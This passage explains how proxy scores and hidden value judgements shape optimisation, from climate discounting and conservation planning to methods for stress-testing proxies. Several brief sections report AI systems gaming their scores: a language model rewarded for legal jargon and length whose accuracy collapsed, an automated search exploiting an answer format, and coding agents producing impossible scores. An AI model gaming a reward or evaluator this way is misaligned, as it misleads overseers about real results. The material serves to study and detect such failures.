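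Changing the discount rate can reverse a choice even when the forecasts stay the same. Suppose a planner can fund either a project that prevents a loss of 100 next year or one that prevents a loss of 1,000 a century from now. At 2%, the long-term project is better, with a present value of 138 against 98. At 3%, the short-term project is better, at 97 against 52.

Economists often build the rate from the Ramsey formula,

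$$r = \delta + \eta g.$$

Here $g$ is the expected growth in consumption per person, and $\eta$ describes how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If future people are richer than we are, an extra pound will matter less to them. The remaining term, $\delta$, discounts people's welfare merely because they live later. Growth is a forecast, $\delta$ is mainly an ethical choice, and $\eta$ involves some of both.

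Two analyses of climate change show how much these terms matter. The Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006, used $\delta$ of 0.1%, $\eta$ of 1 and growth of 1.3%, giving a rate of 1.4%. Nicholas Stern thought it wrong to value people less for being born later, and kept the 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive. The economist William Nordhaus used $\delta$ of roughly 1.5%, $\eta$ of 2 and growth of 2%, giving 5.5%, so that the rate would match what investors earn in markets. The loss of 1,000 in a century is worth 249 at Stern's rate and about 5 at Nordhaus's.

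Using market rates doesn't avoid the ethical questions, because people who will live a century from now can't bid in today's markets. The best argument for using them is that money invested elsewhere at 5.5% might leave those people better off than a climate policy that returns 2%. That is a good reason to reject the climate policy only if the present generation, instead of spending the money, will invest it and preserve the proceeds for them. Market rates also suit some losses better than others, since extra income might not compensate anyone for the extinction of a species.

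The social cost of carbon puts this problem into a single number. It estimates, in dollars, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, much of which will happen many decades from now. In 2023 the EPA published these estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020:

| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 |
| 2.0% | $190 |
| 1.5% | $340 |

A policy that cuts emissions for $150 a tonne passes a cost–benefit test at a discount rate of 2% but fails at 2.5%. The choice of whose losses count can matter even more. During Donald Trump's first term, the EPA counted only damage within the United States, which it estimated at about $7 a tonne using a 3% rate. Earlier federal estimates, which included damage in the rest of the world, were about seven times as high.

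In January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the group setting federal estimates of the social cost of carbon, withdrew its figures, and called the measure politicised and poorly grounded in science. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law plainly requires it. The administration also replaced 2023 guidance that used a general discount rate of 2% with the 2003 version, which recommends 3% and 7%. The estimates are uncertain, but leaving them out of a dollar total counts the damage from emissions as zero.

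### The price behind a constraint

Some constraints describe physical limits, such as that a wetland will not form on a steep slope. Others are decisions, which can express the same value judgements as a weight in the score.

Let $C(T)$ be the lowest cost of protecting $T$ per cent of a habitat. Suppose that protecting 17% would cost £40 million and protecting 18% would cost £43 million. The difference of £3 million is the shadow price of the extra point, meaning the cost of tightening the constraint by one unit. For problems with smoothly varying quantities, a solver can report the shadow price as the slope of the cost curve,

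$$\lambda = \frac{dC}{dT}.$$

When each site is a yes-or-no choice, costs rise in jumps, so the planner has to solve the problem at both targets and subtract.

A planner who knows the price and still chooses 18% implicitly values the extra point at £3 million or more, and one who stops at 17% values it at £3 million or less. A score with no target, which awarded £3.5 million for each point of coverage and subtracted the costs, would also lead the search to prefer 18% to 17%. Anyone reading that score can see the £3.5 million, but the price of a target has to be calculated.

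This reasoning needs care when the planner did not choose the target. Officials who adopt 17% because a treaty requires it may never have seen the cost. The shadow price then measures what the target costs them, but we can't infer from it how much they value the habitat.

Planners can price other constraints in the same way:

- A budget has a shadow price in coverage. If the next point costs £3 million and planners can buy part of it, another £1 million would protect about a third of a point.
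- A locked-in site has a price if a cheaper plan would leave it out. If the best plan costs £40 million with an old reserve locked in and £34 million without it, keeping the reserve costs £6 million. The reserve may be worth that for reasons the score omits, such as local affection or a legal promise.
- An excluded option also has a price, but it is easy to overlook because nobody sees the plan that the search would have found. Exclusions can be wise. The hospital search in Medi-Sim could not edit the audit rules, so it could not raise profits by abolishing audits.

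### Constraints and defaults in prioritizr

A tutorial for prioritizr, free software for choosing conservation sites, contains most of these decisions in a few lines of code. It divides Tasmania into 1,130 units of land and looks for the cheapest set that covers 17% of each of 33 vegetation communities. The set must include 257 units that are already largely protected.

The code counts only vegetation, so it covers animals only as far as they depend on that vegetation. It sets the same percentage target for every community, however rare or threatened. It treats a whole unit as protected if existing reserves cover at least half of it. The data also mark some units for exclusion, but the example does not apply that rule. Cost means the value of the land without buildings or other improvements. Giakoumi, Richardson and colleagues define cost much more broadly in *Advances in systematic conservation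 planning to meet global biodiversity goals*, to include management, lost livelihoods and even the loss of cultural or spiritual value. A search using that definition could choose different land.

The uniform target also implies very different shadow prices across communities. The solver discarded 19 of the 33 targets before its search, probably because existing reserves already met them. Those targets would have a shadow price of zero, while a target for a community found mainly on expensive farmland could have a high one.

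The software's tolerance for error can also affect how much a plan spends. By default, prioritizr accepts a plan once its total cost is provably within 10% of the best possible. In the tutorial's first run, the total was 9,019, most of it the value of land already in reserves, so 10% was about 900. The cheapest set of new sites costs 354. prioritizr could therefore have accepted a plan that spent more than three times as much on new land as necessary. The tutorial avoids this by setting the cost of existing reserves to zero and solving the problem exactly.

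The cheapest plan scatters small reserves across the island. To get a more compact plan, planners can penalise the length of the reserves' boundaries, but the penalty has no natural unit. The tutorial finds by trial and error that a penalty of about 1.15 gathers the selected land into a single reserve, while much smaller values leave it scattered. Alternatively, planners can cap the total cost and look for the most compact plan below the cap. The tutorial tries nine evenly spaced caps from 355 to 1,772.

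A councillor would not know whether the penalty should be 0.02 or 0.17, but could decide whether a more compact network is worth another 177, so the second method makes the value judgement much easier to see. The tutorial still has to assume an upper limit, which is that spending more than four times the cheapest plan's cost on compactness would be impractical.

Neither method justifies setting the target at 17%. George Wilhere, an American conservation biologist, argued in *The How-Much-Is-Enough Myth* (2008) that "how much is enough?" is a policy question that science alone cannot answer. Biologists might estimate that protecting 20% of a habitat gives a species an 80% chance of surviving for a century, and that protecting 40% raises it to 95%. Whether 80% is acceptable depends on how people value the species and the other uses of the land. A biologist who says 40% is scientifically necessary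 has added a personal judgement about acceptable risk. Science can still rule out some targets. If the species would almost certainly die out with 5% of its habitat, a government can't consistently promise to save it and protect only 5%.

### Plans built from four viewpoints

Conservationists disagree about what to protect. Cunningham, Crick and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling diverse viewpoints within systematic conservation planning*, measured how much this disagreement changes a map of conservation priorities. They divided Great Britain into 10-kilometre squares and mapped 445 priority species along with carbon storage, farmland value, recreation, flood control, pollination, wilderness and scenery. They invented four sets of weights for these features, which they call caricatures, and used a planning program to rank the squares under each set.

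| Viewpoint | Main priorities | Average share of species' ranges covered by the top 17% of land |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Species and wilderness | 40.3% |
| New | Species together with most economic and social benefits | 17.9% |
| Market | Species, carbon and pollination, while avoiding valuable farmland | 8.6% |
| Local social | Recreation, flood control and scenery, with less weight on species | 25.9% |

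The market plan gave species as much weight as carbon, but it covered only about half as much of the species' ranges as a random choice of land would on average. The local social plan gave species half that weight and covered three times as much. A plan's weights are therefore not enough to predict what it will deliver, because the result also depends on where the other valued things are. The market plan favoured carbon-rich uplands, mostly in Scotland, while the local social plan favoured land near English cities, where more of the species' ranges probably lie.

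Cunningham and colleagues also tested two ways to combine the viewpoints. Their "inclusive" plan adds up each square's rank under all four. If some viewpoints are similar, this method counts their shared preferences more than once. The "pluralist" plan corrects for the overlap and gives more influence to distinctive viewpoints.

Each plan's score for a feature is the amount it secures as a share of the most that any plan could secure on the same amount of land. With 17% of land selected, the average score was 60.0% for the inclusive plan and 59.0% for the pluralist one, but the worst-served feature reached only 27.6% under the inclusive plan, compared with 42.3% under the pluralist plan. Giving up one percentage point on average to gain almost 15 for the worst-served feature seems a good trade, though someone who cares only about the average would refuse it. Choosing how to combine values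 is therefore another value judgement.

Nobody surveyed conservationists to obtain the weights, so the study can't show how much real groups disagree. If the method gives distinctive views more influence, a real group could also gain by exaggerating how unusual its priorities are.

### Which kind of fairness

A planner asked for a fair plan must still decide what "fair" means. The Aichi target called for "equitably managed" protected areas but did not define the term. Law, Bennett and colleagues distinguish several meanings in *Equity trade-offs in conservation decision making*. Equity can concern who gets the benefits and bears the burdens, who takes part in the decision, and whose rights and knowledge planners respect. It can also concern the wider conditions, such as power and education, that affect whether people can achieve any of these forms of equity.

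These aims can conflict. Law and colleagues illustrate this with sharing a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses. The procedure is fair and should produce equal pieces, but if one person is hungry and the other is watching their weight, they will not benefit equally.

Planning studies often measure fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and rises towards 1 as the shares become more unequal. Suppose two fishing villages share a catch of 100 tonnes, and one needs 80 tonnes while the other needs 20. Giving each village what it needs produces a Gini coefficient of 0.3. Giving each 50 tonnes produces a coefficient of 0 but leaves the first village 30 tonnes short. An optimiser that minimises the coefficient would choose the equal split. Giving each village only 10 tonnes would score equally well, because the coefficient does not depend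 on the total. Law and colleagues point out that such measures capture inequality, which is different from unfairness.

People may also leave out objectives they would readily endorse. Martin, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Setting conservation objectives with value-focused thinking*, worked with 12 planning teams at a large conservation organisation. Value-focused thinking starts with what people care about before considering what to do. Each participant listed personal values, and the teams turned these into a shared, organised set of objectives. Individuals had named only some of the objectives their team adopted, so a score written by one analyst could easily omit something the team wants.

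Participants also had trouble identifying both ends, which matter in themselves, and means, which matter because they help achieve an end. The distinction is important for proxies because a team that lists "connected habitat" as an end, rather than as a means to wildlife survival, has no reason to check whether connections help wildlife. Martin and colleagues' comparison of lists of objectives is good evidence that people overlook some objectives, but it does not show that the exercise improved any conservation work.

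### Tax policy with a stated goal

Writing a goal as a formula can improve public debate but can also narrow it. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, explore both effects through a thought experiment in which a state uses AI to adjust its tax system to reduce economic inequality. They conclude that such a system is possible, and their objections concern what would happen if it worked.

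They see a benefit in the state having to write down its goal. Politicians can promise a "fair" tax system while meaning different things by it, but a program needs a formula that the public can inspect and dispute. In one version of the AI Economist, the simulated economy described earlier, the planner maximises equality multiplied by productivity. If equality rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the score improves as long as productivity falls by less than a sixth. Voters could argue about whether that exchange is reasonable, which would be much harder with a vague promise.

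Optimising for one goal excludes competing political values. Mökander and Schroeder add that it overrides citizens' sense of their obligations to one another and weakens the idea that people govern themselves. Someone who willingly pays tax as a duty to fellow citizens may object to a system that treats the payment only as a way to change an inequality statistic. Adding a term for "civic duty" to the formula would not answer that objection, because the person objects to being managed by formula at all.

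Planner constraints could protect some of the excluded values, for example by ruling out retroactive taxes or limiting how often rates change. But they couldn't restore the process by which people argue, compromise and sometimes change their minds about what taxes are for. The gain in openness depends on the government publishing the formula and on a legislature having the power and time to change it. If officials keep the formula secret, or the program adjusts taxes faster than anyone can debate them, the public gets the narrower goal without the gain in openness.

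### Failure relative to a stated objective

The market plan for Great Britain may be a success if its sponsors wanted to store carbon without giving up good farmland, and a failure if they wanted to save the priority species. The scores and the map are the same either way, so they can't show whether the proxy failed.

To diagnose a Goodhart failure, an analyst needs a stated objective and evidence that selecting for the score achieved less of that objective than one would expect from the score. Without a stated objective, an analyst can show only that the score rose while something else fell. If two groups have different objectives, an analyst can test the same score against each and may find a Goodhart failure for only one group.

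Planners should state the objective before the search begins. Otherwise the sponsors of a disappointing plan can claim afterwards that they wanted whatever it produced, and its opponents can blame the metric for any result they dislike. People sometimes discover what they want only when they see a plan, and they are entitled to change the objective. If they do, they need to check the proxy again, because evidence that it tracked the old objective may not apply to the new one.

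## Ways to stress-test a proxy before trusting it

A stress test is an attempt to find designs, assumptions or responses under which a proxy misleads. It requires a stated objective and a second source of evidence about that objective, such as field data, a rival model or a held-out evaluator (an independent score not used in the search). Researchers use at least seven kinds of stress test, which find different faults, so an important decision usually needs several.

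### Plotting the proxy against a held-out score

In the simplest test, the planner saves the design with the best proxy score after 10, 100, 1,000 and more candidates, scores each saved design with the held-out evaluator, and plots both scores against the number of candidates searched. Repeating the search from different random starts shows how much each curve varies by chance.

The warning sign is a held-out score that levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising. A widening gap between the two is not enough, because in the simple model of noisy scores the gap kept growing while the winners kept improving. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the loss from selecting under a miscalibrated score the "overfitting tax". The more candidates a search ranks, the more likely the proxy is to overrate the winner. This depends on the total number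 scored, so spreading the same number of candidates over more generations need not reduce the tax.

In a protein design example from *Janus* (2026), the proxy was a model trained on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein. As the search moved away from those variants, the proxy score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

The choice of horizontal axis matters because two searches with the same number of proposals can differ a lot in effort. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 searches and found that one proposed program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, the pieces of text that language models process.

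The test also has to be repeated when the search is allowed to change more of the system. *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026) used a small language model as a stand-in for one about 1,000 times larger in a document-search task. When the search could change only how documents were labelled, the two models ranked candidates similarly (rank correlation 0.90). When it could also change how the models were trained, the small model's score rose from 52.10% to 62.85%, but the large model's fell to 76.12%.

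A search uses only the order of the scores, so a planner can also measure how often the proxy puts a pair of candidates in the same order as the full evaluation does. *LEVI* (2026) calls this rank faithfulness. It is most informative when measured among the finalists, because a proxy that separates good plans from terrible ones can still rank the good ones badly.

### A rolling correlation and its blind spots

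Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, propose two running measures. One is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent results. The other, the Regret Gap, is

$$\mathrm{RG}_t = \big[\bar{P}(t)-\bar{P}(0)\big] - \alpha\,\big[\bar{G}(t)-\bar{G}(0)\big],$$

where $\bar{P}$ and $\bar{G}$ are smoothed proxy and true rewards. The constant $\alpha$ converts between their scales and comes from the first tenth of training, when the method assumes that the two move together.

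In one experiment, a language model was trained to answer yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded only for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. Its responses grew until they reached the length limit, which left no room for the final answer line. At the end of training, the rolling correlation was −0.020 and the Regret Gap was 1.097.

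Both measures would have signalled a problem, but neither is easy to interpret. The correlation stayed near zero throughout, so it can't show whether the proxy stopped working or never worked. The Regret Gap's assumption also failed, because accuracy on a small test set had already dropped from 50% to 33% during the first tenth of training, while the proxy score was rising.

The held-out "true" reward was also flawed, because on its own it showed little of the collapse. It gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The average fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03 because the model gave fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones.

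A third diagnostic was meant to detect answers that only looked lawyerly, but its score depended almost entirely on length and stayed near the maximum. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a check must be structurally independent of the proxy. They trained one model once, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other cases.

### Re-scoring the winners

The next test is to check whether a design won because of a choice that another competent planner would have made differently. The planner lists the defensible alternatives, such as other indices, dispersal distances, weights and budgets, and re-scores the winning design under each. Re-scoring can show that the design is fragile, but finding a sturdier one requires new searches. If time allows, the planner therefore repeats the search under each alternative and counts how often each site appears in the winning plans.

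This test would flag the corridor that was the best purchase for one assumed species and a poor one for another. Its useful result is a list of the sites that nearly every plan includes, which a planner can buy while postponing the rest.

Defensible choices can vary widely. For *Same data, different analysts* (2025), Elliot Gould and colleagues recruited 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists to answer set questions from one of two datasets. Estimates of how grass cover affects eucalyptus seedlings ranged from negative to positive, and about a third were statistically significant in one direction or the other.

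Re-scoring misses anything that all the alternative indices leave out. If none of them accounts for predatory fish, a plan that spreads the fish can score well on ten indices. The indices also don't deserve equal weight. In the Dutch field data, IIC had no detectable relation to any of the three species, so a good IIC score would add little evidence for a plan.

Averaging several proxies may not help much. In an experiment on language-model answers, Liu and colleagues found that optimising a group of scorers raised true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12, while penalising distance from the reference policy raised it to 16.51.

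### The worst objective that fits the evidence

Planners can also turn the problem around and look for the most damaging true objective that is still consistent with what they know about the proxy. Liu and colleagues' max-min method, from April 2026, assumes only that the true objective has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy on the reference designs. It then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{G\in\mathcal{G}_r}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G].$$

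Here $\pi$ is a way of choosing designs or actions, and $\mathcal{G}_r$ contains every standardised objective with that correlation. The inner minimum is the stress test, and the outer maximum finds the policy that does best on it.

The worst objective has an exact formula. In the notation of the correlation bound, where $M$ is the proxy score and $w$ is how much more often the search picks a design than the reference process does, it is

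$$G_{\text{worst}} = rM-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{w-1-\Delta_M M}{\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_M^2}}.$$

The second term lowers the value of designs that the search favours more than their scores would explain. Suppose a search returns only two-fifths of the designs that pass the earlier proxy, which has $r=0.8$ and passes half of all designs. In the worst case, the returned designs are worth −0.24, the passing designs it skipped are worth 1.49, and the failing designs are worth −0.80. The planner should therefore ask how the returned designs differ from the other designs that passed.

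A second version of the method assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights, and finds the weights that make the chosen policy look worst. A large weight on a feature suggests that the policy is vulnerable there. In the pandemic simulator, the worst case for one policy put a weight of 0.97 on political cost, which the policy's proxy had left out. But the method could identify political cost only because the researchers had added it to the list of features for the evaluation.

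The weights can also be unstable. While one traffic policy was training, the worst case put heavy weight on acceleration and almost none on headway, the distance between cars. Liu and colleagues report nearly the opposite for the finished policies.

The general test is demanding. It never certified an improvement, because the max-min policy's worst case was below the reference policy in all five simulators. In the traffic simulator, the max-min policy had a worst-case value of −268 standard deviations, compared with about −19,600 for a policy trained with the older distance penalty, but the older method did better on the true reward, at −666 against −750. The version of the test with features certified gains of 0.20 and 0.65 in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but these became losses of 0.12 and 0.17 when the evaluation used the true reward's features.

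These figures also leave out situations that the reference policy never reached. Neither the method nor the correlation bound puts a limit on the harm in those situations.

### Choosing the correlation

The test depends on $r$, which planners rarely know. Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values of $r$, and the table shows the true rewards for five of them. Numbers closer to zero are better, and the scales differ between columns.

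| Assumed $r$ | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.27 | −118.3 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.75 | −125.1 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.01 | −51.7 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.05 | −48.2 |
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |

Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate assumed correlation $r$, because values of 0.3 to 0.4 worked well in traffic and in a small gardening simulation. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, those values produced policies much worse than the reference. A low $r$ is also an unsafe default, because it gave some of the worst results here, even though in theory it should keep the search close to the reference policy.

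A planner can estimate $r$ by measuring the true objective on some reference designs. If the correlation across 50 surveyed sites is 0.6, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.75, so $r$ remains very uncertain even after a fairly large survey. Liu and colleagues also propose, as future work, choosing the policy that minimises the largest shortfall across all plausible values of $r$.

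### Letting people respond

A test that holds people's behaviour fixed overrates any rule that only moves a problem elsewhere. To check for this, the planner lists everything that people under the rule could change, then scores the rule twice, first with their behaviour fixed and then after they respond. The planner records each response separately and tightens the rule against one response at a time to see which others increase.

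Wang and colleagues found that audits against up-coding more than doubled the selection of simple patients. They say a hospital rule succeeds only if every diagnostic stays acceptable, both on average and across repeated runs. This standard is stricter than the total their search maximised, in which shorter waits could make up for more rejections.

For a habitat payment, the list of responses might include which land farmers offer, what price they ask, what they clear elsewhere and whether they plough up the habitat when the contract ends. The test misses any response left off the list.

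Real people can supply some of the missing responses. In *Agglomeration bonus* (2002), Gregory Parkhurst and colleagues had volunteers play landowners in a laboratory. The players always produced fragmented habitat without a bonus for conserving land next to a neighbour's conserved land, but found the best arrangement with one. Volunteers playing for small sums have less reason to look for loopholes than farmers whose income depends on the rule, so a failure in the laboratory is more informative than a pass.

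### Running the whole policy in rival models

Fisheries scientists have the most developed version of this test, called management strategy evaluation. It tests harvest rules, such as "raise the catch limit by 10% when the survey index rises by 10%". The survey index is a proxy for the number of fish in the sea.

The scientists first build several models of the fish population that all fit past data but differ on uncertain points, such as how fast the fish breed. In each model, the computer generates a survey with realistic errors, applies the harvest rule to it, removes the resulting catch and advances the model by a year. After several simulated decades, the scientists compare catches and fish numbers with the managers' stated goals. André Punt and colleagues set out the standard advice in *Management strategy evaluation: best practices* (2016). The International Whaling Commission's scientists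 used an early form of this method to design catch limits for whales.

The method reveals feedback that a single comparison of the index with the fish population would miss. A survey that lags two years behind the population may correlate well with it, yet a rule based on that survey can keep raising catches after the population has started to decline.

The commission that manages Atlantic tuna adopted a rule for bluefin this way in 2022. Its scientists tested candidate rules in a main set of 48 population models. The managers wanted no more than a 15% chance of either stock falling below a set limit during years 11 to 30. The chosen rule gave annual catch limits for 2023–2025 of 40,570 tonnes in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean and 2,726 tonnes in the west. The 15% is a value judgement, which the managers had to state before they chose the rule.

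Robust decision making suits problems where nobody can agree on the probabilities of different futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and look for a few conditions those futures share. They then revise the plan and repeat.

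Lempert and David Groves applied it to a southern California water agency in *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change for water management agencies in the American west* (2010). The existing plan risked high costs in futures that combined a large drop in rainfall, a larger-than-expected loss of imported water to climate change, and less rain soaking into the ground. Letting the agency update the plan over time removed 72% of the high-cost outcomes, and also making some investments earlier removed more than 80%.

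Ecologists can test the measurement itself in a similar way. In *The virtual ecologist approach* (2010), Damaris Zurell and colleagues describe simulating a population, simulating an ecologist who samples it imperfectly, and comparing the ecologist's conclusions with the known truth. Siddharth Unnithan Kumar and Samuel Cushman did much the same for connectivity in *Connectivity modelling in conservation science* (2022). They simulated animals with many kinds of movement and compared three mapping methods with the animals' actual routes. Two methods were the most accurate in nearly all cases, while the third, which joins sites by the routes of least resistance, did worse. The study tested predictions of movement, but not whether a population would survive in a landscape mapped as well connected.

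Rival models are useful only if they differ in the ways that matter, and they can easily share an error. The commission for southern bluefin tuna selected a harvest rule in 2005 after testing it in simulations, but shelved it when reviews suggested that fleets had under-reported their catches for years. The models all relied on those catch records, so their agreement did not reveal the possible error.

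### Checking against outcomes

Real outcomes can reveal a fault that every model shares. A planner can run a pilot, ideally choosing at random which sites start first, or use matching to estimate what past policies achieved. With either method, the planner can compare the change in the proxy with the change in the objective.

Pilots often need more data than people expect. Suppose the standard deviation of newt counts equals their average. Detecting a 30% increase with the usual 80% power would then take about 175 ponds with new links and 175 without. A smaller pilot can still reveal a disaster, but seeing no effect would not be reassuring.

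Where many earlier experiments exist, researchers can check whether policies that improved the proxy also improved the outcome. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000), by Marc Buyse and colleagues, set out a standard method for medicine. In simplified form, each past experiment $i$ provides an effect on the proxy, $S_i$, and an effect on the outcome, $T_i$. Researchers then fit

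$$T_i = a + b\,S_i + u_i.$$

A good proxy has little scatter $u_i$, so a policy's effect on the proxy closely predicts its effect on the outcome. A negative $a$ suggests that these policies do harm by a route the proxy doesn't measure, such as when machinery kills frogs while building a corridor. Comparing effects this way gives much better evidence than a correlation across patients or ponds, which can't rule out the surrogate paradox.

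Some proxies do well when tested. Daniel Sargent and colleagues (2005) pooled 18 trials of treatment after colon-cancer surgery to test whether survival without a recurrence could stand in for overall survival. Treatment effects on the two measures had a correlation of 0.92 and led to the same conclusion in 23 of 25 comparisons. Many other cancer proxies do worse. In *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology* (2015), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed 65 such correlations and found that 34 were 0.7 or lower.

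*The Surrogate Index* (2019), by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and co-authors, is one of a few examples from social policy. It combined several early outcomes of a Californian job-training programme into one predictor. Employment in the first 18 months would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

Conservation has few randomised experiments to pool for testing a proxy. Even a proxy that passes has been tested only on the kinds of policy already tried. It may not predict the outcome of a drug that works through a new mechanism, or of a habitat network unlike any yet built.

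### Inspecting the winning designs

A score doesn't show why it went up. In *HarnessX* (2026), an automated search adopted a change that raised its score by exploiting the answer format instead of finding better information. The researchers recognised the problem one round later, and only by looking at how the program had obtained the gain.

A reviewer can start by looking for impossible results, such as a plan that costs less than the land it includes. The next step is to remove parts of the design one at a time to see which produce the gain, and to ask whether each would still help in the real world. The reviewer should be someone who did not build the scorer, because its builder may share the assumption that the design exploits. Small gains need checking too, since the scheduling rule that used future information scored only slightly better than the best rule that did not.

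A second AI system can read more designs than a person could. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used one to review every program in a search for the best way to pack 26 circles into a square. It rejected 29 of 352 programs (8.2%) from the stronger of two language models and none from the weaker. They conclude that more capable models need more checking, although they compared only two models, with two runs per condition.

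With the weaker model, the reviewer found nothing and used part of the budget, and the best score was 2.627, compared with 2.636 without review. With the stronger model, the search without a reviewer produced scores above ten billion. After the researchers discarded every score above 3, its best score was 2.63599, the same as with the reviewer. This simple check for impossible values was enough to recover the best score, but it would not catch an exploit that produced a believable one. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer rejected legitimate programs.

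Removing exploits can also change the conclusions people draw from a search. When Oved and colleagues removed them and gave each method the same number of tokens, evolutionary search beat independent attempts by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

Inspection works best for designs that people can read. A reviewer can follow a short payment rule line by line, but a map of 10,000 restored cells may look reasonable no matter how the search produced it. Inspection also misses a proxy that is wrong, because a design can score well without exploiting any loophole and still do no good.

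### How checks wear out

A held-out evaluator stays independent only while nobody uses it to select designs. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good plans on a held-out score whose random error has a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring plan will appear about 1.9 better than it is, so using the held-out score to choose a plan brings back the optimizer's curse. The same thing happens more slowly if the team repeatedly adjusts the proxy until the winning plan passes the held-out check.

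*AIRA_2* (2026), a system for automated AI research, divides its evaluation data into three parts to slow this process. It uses the first to guide the search and the second to choose the final design after the search ends. The AI agents and the program directing them never receive the scores from the third. Planners with little field data may not have enough to divide three ways, but they can at least record how often they have used each check.

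Testing is different from mitigation, which changes the search or the score to make failure less likely. Staying close to reference designs and training a policy against the worst-case objective are both mitigation, but calculating the worst case for a finished plan is a test. Rejecting suspicious programs during a search is also mitigation, because the search then favours programs that get past the reviewer.

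Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe another form of mitigation, in which people compare the optimised policy's behaviour with a reference policy's and a correction to the proxy is learned from their choices. The correction is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where it already agrees with those choices, and mainly lowers the score of rejected behaviour where it does not. On standard reward-hacking problems, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a new score. The repaired score is still a proxy, so it needs testing with evidence that was not used in the repair.

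### A habitat network from start to finish

Suppose a council has £2 million to restore habitat for great crested newts, and a program proposes networks that maximise PC, the probability of connectivity. All the figures in this example are invented.

The council first states its objective, which is to have newts breeding in as many ponds as possible in 30 years. It decides in advance to reject any plan that does worse than the ecologists' ordinary draft. The team keeps two population models out of the search, one for testing along the way and one sealed until the end.

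The team then saves the best plan at several stages of the search and runs each through the first model.

| Plans compared | PC of the best plan | Ponds with newts in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists' draft | 0.030 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.038 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.041 | 23 |

The two scores diverge somewhere after 10,000 plans. The team inspects the last winning plan and finds that much of its extra connectivity runs through a chain of small patches that the land-cover map records as wet grassland but that are part of a golf course. The team repairs the map and repeats the test, and this time the number of ponds levels off at 28.

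Next, the team repeats the search 12 times, once for each combination of three dispersal distances, two indices and two definitions of habitat. Of the 20 fields in the connected plan, 12 appear in at least ten of the winning plans. The other eight appear mainly when the search assumes that newts travel far. The team therefore adds a "core" plan, which is to buy the 12 fields and spend the rest of the money enlarging existing habitat.

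The team looks for the worst plausible objective by listing features that might matter to newts, including some that PC ignores. The worst objective puts most weight on fish, because the connected plan links many more ponds to a stocked lake than ordinary plans do. A survey finds fish in several of those ponds, so the team removes the link to the lake from both plans.

Ten farmers then try out the payment rule in a workshop. Two say they would drain ponds that earn no payment, so the council makes keeping existing ponds a condition of joining. The team runs the workshop again because the new condition might deter farmers from joining.

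The team also runs the revised plans in four versions of the first model. The table shows how many ponds have newts after 30 years.

| Plan | Standard | Newts travel less | Frequent drought | Disease spreads along links | Largest shortfall from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecologists' draft | 21 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 7 |
| Connected | 28 | 20 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Core | 24 | 18 | 16 | 17 | 4 |

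The connected plan has the highest average, at 19 ponds against 18.75 for the core plan, but it does very badly if disease spreads. A council that considered all four versions equally likely and cared only about the average would choose it. This council prefers to limit its largest shortfall, so it chooses the core plan.

The team opens the sealed model only at this point, and it gives 22 ponds for the core plan and 19 for the draft. The plan passes, and the council restores the fields in random order over six years so that ponds near the later fields can serve as a comparison. There are too few ponds to detect a modest benefit, but the comparison could reveal a sudden loss of newts near the new links. If it did, the council would stop building and investigate.
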